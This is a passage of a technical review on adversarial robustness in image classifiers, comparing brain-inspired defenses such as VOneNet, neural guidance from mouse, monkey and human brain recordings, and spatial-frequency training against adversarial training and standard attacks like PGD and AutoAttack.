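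A search over other settings, with up to 128 gradients per step, brought accuracy down to 26.0%. Using 1,000 steps reduced it by another half a percentage point, and restarting the attack from different starting points did not lower it further. Accuracy also fell to zero as the budget grew, which would be unlikely if the gradients were useless.

The most informative check was to train the network with noise and then switch the noise off for the attack and the test. Without noise, the network gives the same answer every time for a given image, so an attacker has no randomness to average over. This version still kept more than half of VOneNet's gain in accuracy under attack. A different white-box attack, which searches along the boundary between classes, gave almost the same scores as PGD on it. Most of the improvement at these small perturbation sizes therefore seems to be real and to come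 from what the later layers learned during noisy training.

### An earlier defense with unusable gradients

The precautions were sensible given what had happened to an earlier defense based on neuroscience. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) started from the idea that adding up many small inputs makes a network vulnerable, as in the linear example. A real neuron's branches, called dendrites, often behave like switches, which limits how many inputs can simply add up. Small changes to the inputs may therefore have little effect on the neuron.

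Nayebi and Ganguli added a penalty during training rather than simulating dendrites. The penalty pushed each artificial neuron toward the flat parts of its response curve, where a small change in input hardly changes the output. On the common S-shaped curve, the output there is close to 0 or 1. They tested the networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using FGSM attacks that could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the full brightness range. One network trained with the penalty classified 94.4% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 0% for an ordinary version and 81.7% for an adversarially trained one. Stronger, multi-step attacks also failed in most of the cases they tried.

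Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge offered another explanation in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017). They trained similar networks and found that more than 98% of the gradient values were exactly zero. The rest were about sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network, small enough to be rounding errors. For 97.9% of the images, every value was zero, so FGSM left those images unchanged.

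They fixed this by making the response curves less steep while computing the gradient. This barely changed the network's outputs but gave usable gradients, and the resulting images also fooled the original, steep network. Its accuracy was 96.6% under plain FGSM but fell to 1.7% under the modified attack. The accuracy of a second network with a different response curve fell from 98.0% to 8.4%.

Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not rule out that Nayebi and Ganguli's own networks were different. Their result still removed the evidence for the defense. The original paper had described the flatness of these networks as a source of robustness, but the flatness may only have masked the gradient.

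### Later tests of VOneNet

Hoak and colleagues had to drop all seven VOneNet models from their 2025 survey of human likeness and robustness because AutoAttack would not run on them properly. They attributed this to altered or masked gradients and suspected that earlier work had overestimated the models' robustness.

The suspicion is reasonable, but a failed AutoAttack run doesn't show that VOneNet has low robustness. The standard version of AutoAttack assumes that a model always gives the same output for the same input, and VOneNet's outputs vary by design. AutoAttack has a separate version for randomized models, which averages the gradient over the noise.

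Su and Kempe had already used that version in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023). They put the V1 front end on a small three-layer network and attacked it on CIFAR-10 at the standard budget of 8/255. They also ran 20 steps of PGD, averaging ten gradients at each step.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack, randomized version |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 front end with neuron-like noise | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
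| V1 front end without noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Random fixed filters with neuron-like noise | 68.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Wavelet front end with uniform noise | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

A model's robust accuracy can be no higher than its score under the most successful attack, so the V1 network's is at most 9.5%, slightly worse than guessing among ten classes but better than the undefended network's zero. The adversarially trained network, which had similar clean accuracy, has a lower score of 26.2% across the attacks. On AutoAttack alone, the V1 network would have ranked slightly ahead of it. Running AutoAttack on the VOne models, even the version meant for randomized models, would therefore not have settled the question for Hoak and colleagues.

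The wavelet front end is an off-the-shelf mathematical transform with no settings taken from monkey data. It did about twice as well as the V1 model under PGD, with similar clean accuracy, which shows that a front end can be more robust without copying measurements of neurons. Small oriented wave patterns may still be useful, since wavelets have this form too, much like Gabor filters.

Su and Kempe found that giving every unit in the V1 front end equally strong noise left almost no accuracy under PGD, whereas Dapello, Feather and colleagues found in 2021 that such noise worked about as well as neuron-like noise. The experiments used different images, networks and budgets, so it remains unclear how much the exact type of noise matters.

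CIFAR-10 may also be a somewhat unfair test of VOneNet. Its images are only 32 pixels wide, and Su and Kempe kept the default settings of a front end designed for much larger images. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) adjusted the filters' spacing and frequencies for Tiny ImageNet. But poorly fitting filters can't explain the near-chance result on full-size ImageNet images at 4/255.

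In *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, Shah and Raj (2023) tested a competing defense called R-Blur, which adds noise to an image and then removes sharpness and color away from a chosen point, as in peripheral vision. Under a stronger variant of PGD, R-Blur was up to 15 points more accurate than the V1 front end. Adversarial training was more robust than R-Blur.

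### Regularizing gradients with a model of the lateral geniculate nucleus

A more recent method uses a model of the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), which relays signals from the eyes to V1. *Perceptual Regularization from Human Visual System Models Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Bansal and Kancharla, 2025) uses the LGN model to guide training instead of building it into the network. One added loss term encourages the network's gradients to follow the image structure that the LGN model emphasizes, which is meant to make the network sensitive to parts of a picture that matter to people. Another term encourages stable answers when the input contains noise.

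On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained this way scored 35% under ten-step PGD but 23% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack score is the better measure of robustness because PGD missed many adversarial examples, a particular risk with a method that reshapes gradients.

By that measure the method falls well short of adversarial training. The 2018 model that established PGD training scores 44.0% under AutoAttack at the same budget, and the model by Bartoldson and colleagues scores 73.7%. Even the small adversarially trained network in Su and Kempe's experiment reached 26.2%. Bansal and Kancharla present their method as a lightweight alternative to adversarial training, so its lower computing requirements could still make it useful where moderate protection is enough.

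Their ImageNet result is harder to interpret. Under ten-step PGD at 4/255, the method raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 43% to 48%. An ordinary ResNet usually gets almost nothing right at this budget, so either the baseline network already had some defense or the attack was too weak. With a vision transformer, the gain under AutoAttack was two to three points.

The LGN model's own contribution is also uncertain. Training for stability under noise can improve robustness by itself, and so can smoothing a network's gradients toward almost any target. A fair control would keep the noise term and replace the LGN model with a simple edge detector.

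## Training networks to match recorded brain activity

Engineers could build a simulated V1 because neuroscientists have good equations for it. Nobody has equally good equations for later visual areas, but neuroscientists have recorded their activity. Neural guidance uses these recordings to train a network. As the network learns its task, a second term in the loss pushes its internal responses toward those of a brain that saw the same images. The finished network has an ordinary design and no longer needs the brain data.

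### The combined loss

Every version of the method minimizes a sum of this form:

total loss = task loss + α × mismatch

The task loss is the same as in ordinary training. The mismatch measures how far the network's internal responses differ from the recorded brain responses, and α sets how much it counts. Training is ordinary when α is zero, while a very large α would make the network imitate the brain but learn little from the labels.

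Measuring the mismatch is difficult because a network layer and a brain area have different numbers of units, and no unit corresponds to a particular neuron. Some researchers compare pairs of images, on the principle that two photographs that produce similar activity in the brain should also do so in the network. Others add a small output layer, called a neural head, that predicts the brain's response from the network's features, and use the prediction error as the mismatch. A neural head constrains the network less because it can learn to translate between the two, so its predictions may be accurate even when the similarities between images in the network are quite different from those in the brain.

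### Mouse visual cortex

In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) compared pairs of images using recordings from mice. The mice viewed 5,100 grayscale photographs for half a second each. The researchers chose mice because genetic tools let them record about 8,000 neurons at once in the primary visual cortex (V1).

For each pair of photographs, they computed the cosine similarity of the two patterns of neural activity, which is 1 for patterns that match apart from their overall strength, 0 for unrelated patterns and −1 for opposite ones. They computed the same quantity from the network's features. The mismatch for images i and j is:

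mismatch = [arctanh(S_network(i, j)) − arctanh(S_brain(i, j))]²

The arctanh function stretches the ends of the scale, so before squaring, the gap between similarities of 0.90 and 0.95 counts about seven times as much as the gap between 0 and 0.05. Training also selected which of five layers had to match the mouse data, usually an early one.

Neural responses are noisy, and the mice saw most of the pictures only once. Li and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict each neuron's response from the image, the animal's pupils and its running speed, then computed the similarities from these predictions. When they used the raw recordings instead, the guided network didn't show the same improvement on noisy images.

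The guided network was a ResNet-18 that classified grayscale CIFAR-10 images. It classified about 50% of images correctly under heavy random noise, compared with about 20% for an ordinary version. To test it against white-box attacks, Li and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would fool the network on each of 1,000 images and reported the median, which is roughly the perturbation budget at which robust accuracy falls to 50%.

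| Target for the second loss term | Median change to any pixel value | Median combined change |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.0025, or 0.64/255 | 0.09 |
| Features of another trained network | 0.0028, or 0.71/255 | 0.11 |
| Mouse similarities, shuffled | 0.0030, or 0.77/255 | 0.11 |
| Mouse similarities | 0.0034, or 0.87/255 | 0.13 |
| None, but with adversarial training | 0.029, or 7.4/255 | not reported |

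The mouse data made the network harder to fool. The gain is probably real, because the researchers tried many step sizes and up to 200 steps of PGD, and the guided network contains no added noise or other components that would obstruct the gradient. But the gain is tiny, because attacks still fool the network on half the images with changes of less than 1/255. At the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, about nine times larger, the guided network would probably get almost nothing right, while the adversarially trained network would get nearly half right.

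The result with the shuffled target casts more doubt on the idea that mouse vision produced the gain. Shuffling assigns the similarities to the wrong pairs of images, so they carry no information about what the mice saw. Yet training with the shuffled target still gave more than half of the improvement in the per-pixel measure. Much of the benefit seems to come simply from having a second loss term.

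### Replacing the mice with pixels

Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, tested whether the method needs neural recordings. The image similarities derived from mouse V1 had a correlation of 0.83 with pixel-by-pixel similarities. They kept the loss but replaced the neural similarities with a pixel-based target. The target is about 1 if the pixel similarity of two images is above 0.8, about −1 if it is below −0.8, and 0 otherwise.

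This rule might help because an adversarial example is almost identical, pixel by pixel, to the original picture. In a photograph with typical contrast, randomly raising or lowering every pixel value by 8/255 leaves a similarity to the original of about 0.99, far above the threshold. A network that follows the rule has to respond in nearly the same way to both pictures.

The networks trained on pixel similarities did about as well as those guided by mouse data on images with random noise and on adversarial examples computed for a different network. The two groups also did similarly well against the Boundary Attack, which starts with a large change and shrinks it while the label stays wrong. Neither method helped against SimBA, which makes small changes one at a time and keeps those that lower the model's confidence in the right answer.

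These are all black-box tests, in which the attacker cannot use the model's weights. Attias and colleagues ran no white-box attacks, so they have not shown that pixels could replace the mouse data in the table above. But a simple rule about pixels reproduces several of the benefits that seemed to come from brain data. The failure against SimBA also counts against both methods, because an attacker with full access to the model can do everything SimBA does.

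### Macaque inferior temporal cortex

V1 may be the wrong area to copy because its neurons respond to edges and bars, so slight changes to an image can alter their activity. *Monkey upload*, which describes a method for matching several stages of a network to macaque recordings, raises this objection to earlier work. Li and colleagues also expected matching higher areas to help more. The natural candidate is inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last part of the ventral visual stream, the chain of brain areas that supports object recognition.

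Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations*, recorded neural activity in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of six macaques. They then adjusted trained networks so that a late layer matched the recordings while the networks still recognized objects. By varying the training, they produced many networks that differed in their similarity to IT, which they measured on animals whose recordings they had not used in training. Networks more similar to IT tended to be more robust to attack, and their mistakes were more like people's.

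The graded relationship is better evidence than a single comparison between a guided and an unguided network. However, the white-box test used a perturbation budget of only 1/1020, a sixteenth of the 4/255 usually used on ImageNet. VOneNet also did well against perturbations this small but not at 4/255, so a large gain at 1/1020 is weak evidence of robustness at the usual budget.

The gains carried over to pictures in a different visual style but not to kinds of object missing from the monkey data, which suggests that the networks had not learned a generally more robust way of seeing. Small perturbations can also disrupt the responses of neurons in monkey IT, which may limit how much protection a network could get from copying them. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites the closer match to human behavior but also notes other studies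 in which robust networks still made different errors from people.

### Seven regions of the human brain

*Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test of neural guidance. It used human brain activity from seven different regions to guide seven networks, and tested whether later regions would give more protection than earlier ones, as expected if the brain builds up its robustness in stages.

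The data came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of brain scans of people looking at everyday photographs. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Each measurement covers a cube of tissue 1.8 millimeters wide, so it averages over a very large number of neurons. The main results rely on one participant, who saw 9,841 different photographs, most of them three times. Data from three other people gave a similar pattern.

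These photographs are too few to train a classifier, and most have no single correct label. The researchers therefore trained a separate ResNet-18 for each brain region to predict that region's response to a photograph. They then froze these seven predictors and used them to estimate each region's response to any image, including ones the participant had never seen.

The guided network was another ResNet-18, already trained on photographs, with a neural head attached after its last convolutional block. For a training image x, the mismatch is:

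mismatch = ‖h(x) − g(x)‖²

Here g(x) is the stand-in's list of predicted responses for the region, h(x) is the neural head's output, and the bars mean the straight-line distance between the two lists. The network learned to classify 50 ImageNet categories, chosen to resemble the content of the scanned photographs. The researchers then removed the neural head and attacked the ordinary classifier that remained.

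All seven guided networks kept a larger share of their accuracy under PGD than the unguided one. Guidance from V1 and V2, which process edges and other local detail, gave the smallest gains. V4, an intermediate area, gave a larger gain, and three regions that respond to objects or scenes (LO, VO and PHC) gave larger gains still. TO, which lies farther forward on the side of the brain, gave the largest gain.

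The same order appeared under four other attacks, including AutoAttack. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the result, because one of AutoAttack's components uses no gradients and the classifier has no unusual parts that would require a specially designed attack. The order also held on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes, although the gains were smaller. It held again when the researchers froze the networks, trained a new component to write captions from their features, and attacked the captions. A follow-up paper, *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), reports the same order across five training runs per region.

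### What the controls rule out

A second loss term can make a network more robust even if its target is meaningless, as the shuffled mouse data showed. Shao and colleagues included three controls to check for this.

One control network learned to match the output of a predictor with random weights, which tested whether a neural head and an additional loss were enough to produce the gain. Two others used trained predictors for V1 or TO, but the predictor received a randomly chosen photograph instead of the one the network was classifying. The targets therefore had the statistical properties of brain responses but were unrelated to the image. All three controls were about as easy to attack as the unguided network, so the gain depends on the predicted brain response to each particular image.

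This result is clearer than the one from mice, where shuffling left much of the benefit. The difference may come from the shuffling method. When the target is the response to a new random photograph each time, the neural head can do no better than predict the average response, which requires no change to the rest of the network.

However, none of the controls trained the network to match a target that carried information about the image but didn't come from a brain. Later visual regions carry more information about object categories, so a network might benefit equally from matching another model that had learned those categories without brain data. Li and colleagues did try the features of another trained network, which helped slightly less than shuffled mouse data by the per-pixel measure, but they used an early layer chosen to resemble V1. The fair comparison for TO would be a late layer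 of a network trained without brain data.

The order of the regions is also open to doubt. TO had the clearest fMRI signal and the most accurate predictor, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain its lead. That lead is also surprising for a theory about object recognition, because TO is best known for responding to motion, although there is some evidence that it processes three-dimensional shape.

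### Reading the size of the gain

Shao and colleagues plotted normalized curves, dividing each network's accuracy under attack by its own accuracy on clean images. If one network gets 80% of clean images right and 20% under attack, while another gets 60% and 18%, their normalized scores are 25% and 30%. The second network looks more robust although it classifies fewer attacked images correctly. Normalized scores can show how guidance changes a network's sensitivity to attack, but not how many attacked images it gets right or how much guidance reduced its accuracy on clean images.

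Shao, Ren and colleagues instead use the area under the curve of accuracy against attack budget, from 1/255 to 7/255. This avoids the division, but it combines results from weak and strong attacks into one number, so two networks with the same area could differ considerably at 4/255.

Neither score is comparable with the ImageNet results on RobustBench, because the guided networks choose among 50 categories instead of 1,000, a much easier task. The 2024 comparison covered 16 networks, none of them adversarially trained. The evidence that later brain regions help more is therefore much stronger than the evidence that any region helps enough to serve as a defense.

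### Is it ordinary smoothing?

If a network's loss changes slowly as the pixels change, an attacker needs a larger perturbation to cause a wrong answer. Shao and colleagues measured how quickly the loss changes by searching near each image for the steepest gradient. The guided networks had gentler gradients than the controls, and networks guided by later brain regions generally had gentler gradients than those guided by earlier ones.

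Weight decay is a standard and much easier way to smooth a network. It adds a penalty for large weights, which limits how strongly the network can amplify a small change in its input. The researchers trained five networks with different amounts of weight decay, chosen to cover about the same range of smoothness as the guided networks. More weight decay also made the networks more robust to PGD, so smoothing accounts for some protection.

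Guidance did more than smooth the network, however. On cue-conflict images, the networks guided by later regions classified by shape more often than the weight-decay networks did. The guided networks also differed more from ordinary networks in which photographs they treated as similar, whereas the weight-decay networks closely resembled the ordinary ones. The greater use of shape probably did not cause the robustness, since the shape-biased network trained on Stylized-ImageNet did badly under attack.

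Shao and colleagues computed adversarial examples on the unguided network and tested the other networks on them. The guided networks resisted these examples better than weight-decay networks with similar smoothness scores. The researchers conclude that smoothness can't fully explain the guided networks' robustness.

However, the guided networks may have resisted these adversarial examples only because they differ from the unguided network used to generate them. Adversarial examples transfer best between networks that work in similar ways, and the weight-decay networks are much more like that unguided network. A white-box attack on guided and weight-decay networks of equal smoothness would show whether the guided networks are harder to attack directly.

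### The geometry of categories

The paper's 2025 revision, retitled *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*, offers a geometric explanation. Each photograph produces a pattern of activity in a brain region, and that pattern can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per measurement. Photographs of dogs form one cloud of points, and photographs of cars form another. Neuroscientists call such a cloud a category manifold.

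Shao and colleagues found that these clouds become more compact and easier to separate with a flat boundary along the human ventral stream. A Vision Sciences Society conference abstract on the same work reports that the clouds also have a smaller radius and extend in fewer directions in later regions. Guided networks inherited these properties, and how strongly they did so predicted how much robustness they gained.

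The researchers then tested the geometry on its own with manifold guidance, which matches the network to the brain at the level of whole categories instead of individual images. This alone reproduced the main pattern, in which later brain regions give more robustness. The agreement with the earlier result is qualitative, so it does not show that geometry accounts for the full size of the gain. But it suggests that a network can benefit from a coarse description of how the brain organizes categories, without learning the brain's response to each picture.

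Compact, well-separated clouds leave more room for error, because a perturbation has to move a point farther to get it across the boundary. How much that helps depends on how far a small change in the pixels moves the point:

smallest successful change ≥ distance to the boundary / greatest amplification

The amplification is the furthest the network's internal response can move per unit of change in the image. If guidance doubled both the distance to the boundary and the amplification, this guarantee would be no stronger than before. Ordinary networks already separate the categories of clean images well, but they are vulnerable because tiny perturbations move their responses a long way. The geometric account therefore also needs the smoothness result, which indicates that guidance makes the network less sensitive to small changes in the pixels.

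Shao, Ren and colleagues found that the main rival explanation, that guidance makes networks rely on coarser visual detail, accounts for at most part of the gain. They favor the geometric explanation but say that future work still has to identify which geometric changes matter.

### Costs compared with adversarial training

Only the mouse experiment directly compared guidance with adversarial training. The median image needed a change about 8.5 times larger to fool the adversarially trained network than to fool the guided one. Li and colleagues point out that adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, while guidance gave some protection under more than one measure of change. That is an advantage in principle, but the protection was small on every measure they used.

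Guidance takes less compute than adversarial training. It roughly doubled training time in the mouse experiment, to 4.5 hours on one graphics card. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack runs the network forward and backward eleven times for each weight update, while ordinary training does so once. Classifying an image with a guided network takes no more compute than usual. The human version also requires training a predictor for each brain region, but engineers can reuse these predictors.

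Recording brain activity is the most expensive part of this approach. The main participant in the fMRI experiments viewed photographs about 27,750 times in a high-field scanner, and the monkey study required electrodes in six animals. Later researchers can avoid this expense by using public datasets, but only for the kinds of image those datasets contain. This is a serious limitation if the benefit does not extend to new objects. Attias and colleagues' pixel-based method needs no recordings, and it still gave some improvement when they computed its targets from only 100 images.

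Guiding a network with brain data seems to reduce clean accuracy only modestly. Li and colleagues describe the drop in their network as small, and Attias and colleagues accepted only settings that kept at least 90% of the ordinary network's accuracy. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models lose 7.6 percentage points on average, so a guided network could be the better choice where clean accuracy matters most and attacks are very weak. Li and colleagues also suggested combining guidance with adversarial training. A useful control would be an adversarially trained network with a shuffled brain target, since a second loss term can help even when its target is meaningless.

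## Steering networks toward the spatial frequencies people use

The brain-guided networks may resist attack because training them to match the brain made them ignore fine detail, which small perturbations can easily alter. This explanation is simpler than one based on the geometry of their categories. If it is right, engineers could do without brain recordings and either train networks directly to use coarse detail or blur every image before classifying it. Vision scientists measure coarseness by spatial frequency, and researchers have proposed two frequency ranges as the source of the protection.

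### Splitting an image into frequencies

Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns, each with its own direction, strength and position. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of times it goes from light to dark and back across the picture, in cycles per image. Low frequencies carry the layout, such as a bright sky above dark ground, while high frequencies carry details such as fur, small print and sharp edges. The finest possible pattern alternates light and dark pixels, so a picture 224 pixels wide has frequencies up to 112 cycles per image. An octave is a doubling of frequency, such as from 28 to 56 cycles per image.

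The Fourier transform calculates each wave's strength, or amplitude, and its position, or phase. To remove a band of frequencies, a researcher sets their amplitudes to zero and adds the other waves back together. Blurring has a similar but more gradual effect. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and the weights follow a bell curve with a width of σ pixels. In a picture N pixels wide, a wave of f cycles keeps this share of its amplitude:

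share = exp(−2π²σ²f² / N²)

With σ = 1.5 and N = 224, a wave of 3.5 cycles keeps 99% of its amplitude, one of 28 cycles keeps 50%, and one of 56 cycles keeps 6%.

High frequencies are more useful to networks than they look to people. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained networks on ImageNet pictures stripped of everything but fine detail. What remained was nearly invisible to people, yet the networks classified more than half the pictures correctly. Ordinary training does nothing to discourage networks from using this information.

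### Two hypotheses

A group that included Li and Brendel from the mouse experiment made the case for low frequencies in a 2022 preprint, *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information in natural images*. According to Shao and colleagues' 2026 follow-up on brain guidance, the group found that brain-guided networks relied more on low frequencies and that putting a fixed blur layer in front of a network could make it more robust. The hypothesis is plausible because later areas of the ventral visual stream increasingly prefer low frequencies. Coarse features also average over many pixels, which weakens fine perturbations, as the smooth filters of adversarially trained networks do.

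The rival hypothesis involves a narrow band in the middle of the frequency range. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) measured which frequencies people need to recognize objects. Fourteen people sorted 1,100 gray, low-contrast photographs into 16 categories, with noise of varying strength added to one of seven octaves at a time. If noise in an octave makes objects unrecognizable, people must be using that octave. The researchers found the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50% in each octave, then fitted a bell curve to the results.

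People relied on a band just one octave wide, at about 28 to 56 cycles per image, which the researchers call the human channel. Earlier experiments had found similarly narrow bands for recognizing letters and detecting stripes. In the same test, 76 networks had channels between 2.3 and 6.0 octaves wide. Noise at frequencies above and below the human channel therefore disrupted the networks but not the people.

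Subramanian and colleagues compared versions of ResNet-50 that had undergone increasing amounts of adversarial training and found that the more robust versions had wider, less humanlike channels. This conflicts with their suggestion that networks with narrower channels might be more robust. Among these versions, the channel's width, center and noise sensitivity together explained 66% of the variation in accuracy under attack. Across all 76 networks in the study, width had no significant relationship with robustness, but most of those networks had very little robustness. Narrower channels did go with greater shape bias, but shape bias is a poor guide to robustness.

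The two hypotheses are hard to separate with blur alone. The 2022 study reportedly got its best results with σ = 1.5, which leaves about a quarter of the amplitude at the middle of the human channel. A benefit from blurring could therefore come from the low frequencies or from what remains in the human channel.

### Which frequencies the brain-guided networks use

Shao and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. They took the seven brain-guided networks and four controls from their earlier work and used attacks to measure how much each network relied on different frequencies. An attack limited in size should concentrate on the frequencies the network is most sensitive to. They attacked each network with PGD at 4/255, kept the perturbations that changed a correct answer, and calculated the share of each perturbation's power in each octave.

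They then compared the change in each share, relative to the unguided network, with the gain in robustness. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the networks fall in the same order on both measures.

| Frequencies, in cycles per image | Correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (the human channel) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

Both hypotheses seem to fit the finding that more robust networks had more of the perturbation in the human channel and at the lowest frequencies, and less in the finest detail. But the negative correlation at 7 to 14 cycles is harder to explain if lower frequencies are always better. Attacks with other budgets, attacks with a limit on the combined size of the changes, and single-step attacks all gave much the same frequency profiles.

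The method may produce part of this correlation automatically. The shares add up to 100%, so if a network becomes less sensitive to the finest detail, the shares of other frequencies rise even if the network uses them no more than before. An experiment that changed the preference directly would be much better evidence.

### Imposing each preference directly

For this experiment, Shao and colleagues trained new networks on altered photographs. They used phase scrambling, which keeps the amplitude of every wave but shifts some of the waves to random positions. Edges exist because many waves line up at the same place, so scrambling a band destroys its useful structure without changing its overall strength. For a wave with phase φ, the new phase is:

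new phase = angle of [M × e^(iφ) + (1 − M) × e^(iρ)]

Here ρ is a random phase and M runs from 0 to 1. The wave stays in place when M is 1 and moves to a random position when M is 0. Setting M to 1 in one band and 0 elsewhere produces a picture in which only that band is informative.

One version left only the human channel intact, and another left only the frequencies below 3.5 cycles intact. Two others used Gaussian blur curves to set M, one with σ = 1.5, as in the 2022 study, and one with a mix of widths to imitate the range of blur people experience. Both kept low frequencies and part of the human channel. The researchers altered 30% of the training images for a weak preference and 50% for a strong one. For each condition, they trained five ResNet-18s from scratch on the same 50 ImageNet categories as before, then attacked them with PGD on unaltered test photographs at budgets from 1/255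 to 7/255.

Training networks on pictures with only the human channel intact lowered their accuracy under attack, and the stronger preference lowered it further. The attacks showed that these networks did rely more on the human channel, as intended. The three kinds of low-frequency training left robustness unchanged or improved it slightly. Networks trained on a mixture of pictures, some with only the human channel intact and some with only the lowest frequencies, were less robust than the baseline. This mixture had raised reliance on both bands, as brain guidance does.

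The researchers also tried the reverse, scrambling one band and leaving the others intact. Scrambling the human channel reduced robustness, but scrambling the frequencies below 3.5 cycles reduced it more. The human channel therefore contributes to robustness, but networks don't depend on it for this the way people depend on it for recognition.

To test whether the small benefit from low frequencies could explain the effect of brain guidance, Shao and colleagues trained more networks with a recipe as close as possible to that of the guided ones. A network trained to prefer frequencies below 3.5 cycles showed about twice the guided networks' shift toward low frequencies but was no more robust than any of the seven guided networks. Training with the mixture of blur widths made the shift up to four times as large, but robustness only matched that of the network guided by LO, one of the object-selective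 regions. If low frequencies were the main cause, a larger shift should have given more protection.

The networks trained on scrambled pictures also didn't become much more like the brain. Shao and colleagues compared which photographs each network treated as similar with which ones produced similar activity in V1, V4 and TO, and most of the networks matched the brain about as well as the baseline did. The researchers suggest that training on selected frequencies teaches a network which frequencies contain information but not which information to use. The frequency preferences of guided networks would then be a side effect of learning more brain-like features.

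The correlation of 0.98 was weak evidence of a cause because brain guidance changes many properties of a network at once, and any of them could correlate with robustness without causing it. When the researchers changed the network's reliance on the human channel without using brain data, the relationship reversed. The evidence against low frequencies is less complete, because they did help a little. PGD was the only attack in these comparisons, so even that small gain could shrink under a stronger attack.

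Shao and colleagues note that altering the training pictures shifts the preferences of the whole network, whereas neurons within even a small patch of visual cortex prefer a wide range of frequencies. Some of that tuning may come from the brain's wiring rather than from experience. Building the tuning into individual units might therefore work where changing the training data did not. VOneNet does this with fixed filters, but removing the high-frequency ones made it less robust, which gives little support to the low-frequency hypothesis.

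### Attacks can use any frequency

An attacker looks for whatever changes the network's output, so the frequencies in an adversarial perturbation depend on the network and its training data. This makes the low-frequency hypothesis less convincing than it would be if perturbations consisted mainly of fine detail. Many researchers believed they did, partly because perturbations are hard to see and often look like static.

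Yin and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks by adding waves to the images, one frequency at a time. An ordinary network made many errors at every frequency except the very lowest. PGD perturbations against it were spread across all frequencies, so they had much more fine detail than a natural photograph. Perturbations against an adversarially trained network were concentrated at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues conclude that one shouldn't expect removing high frequencies to stop an attacker, who can search for errors at low frequencies.

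The frequencies a network is most sensitive to also depend on its training dataset. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) restricted attacks to one frequency at a time. High-frequency attacks worked best against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but ordinary networks trained on ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet were most sensitive to low and middle frequencies. The difference remained when the researchers shrank the larger pictures, so image size alone didn't explain it. Much of the belief that attacks rely on high frequencies had come from experiments on CIFAR-10.

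The frequencies that make an attack effective also depend on the network's architecture. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, attacked networks and then removed high frequencies from the altered images. With convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy recovered from 0% to about 40% at the best setting. Vision transformers had trouble even when only low and middle frequencies remained. Because the images were filtered after the attack, the 40% indicates which frequencies made those particular perturbations effective, but it doesn't measure how well a filter would work against an attacker who expected it.

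Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, tested the hypothesis by adding a penalty to the training loss for differences between a network's output for a photograph and its output for a version containing only low frequencies. A second variant also penalized differences from a version containing only high frequencies. The table shows the best accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.03, or about 7.7/255. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers, and Small ImageNet is the researchers' own ten-class subset of ImageNet.

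| Dataset | Low-frequency penalty | Low- and high-frequency penalties |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 41% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 12% |
| Small ImageNet | 0% | 36% |

The low-frequency penalty worked only on house numbers, which people and networks can read from coarse shapes. It gave no protection on the other two datasets, which have useful information at all frequencies. Adding the high-frequency penalty helped on both, which is the opposite of what the low-frequency hypothesis predicts. The researchers followed published advice for detecting gradient masking, but a test with AutoAttack would make the 36% result more convincing.

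In a separate experiment, Bernhard and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images without high frequencies. The perturbations that fooled this network were mostly low-frequency. Changing the features the network used had changed which perturbations fooled it, but the network was still vulnerable.

Frequency penalties may be more useful alongside adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, one combination raised accuracy under attack from 55% to 60% with no loss of clean accuracy, though it used the high-frequency penalty. On SVHN, the best combinations raised accuracy under attack from 54% to 66% and lowered clean accuracy by about one point.

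### Blurring the input as a defense

Blur is an attractive defense because it needs no retraining and works with any image model. It is also easy for an attacker to take into account. Blurring an altered image gives the same result as blurring the image and the perturbation separately and adding them together:

blur(x + δ) = blur(x) + blur(δ)

The attacker can treat the blur as the network's first layer, compute the gradient through it, and choose a perturbation that survives the blur. Blurring would remove a checkerboard of light and dark pixels but not a smooth pattern. With σ = 1.5, a wave with 3.5 cycles and a height of 4/255 keeps 99% of its height after blurring. Blur could therefore help somewhat by leaving the attacker fewer patterns to choose from, but it hardly weakens the coarse ones.

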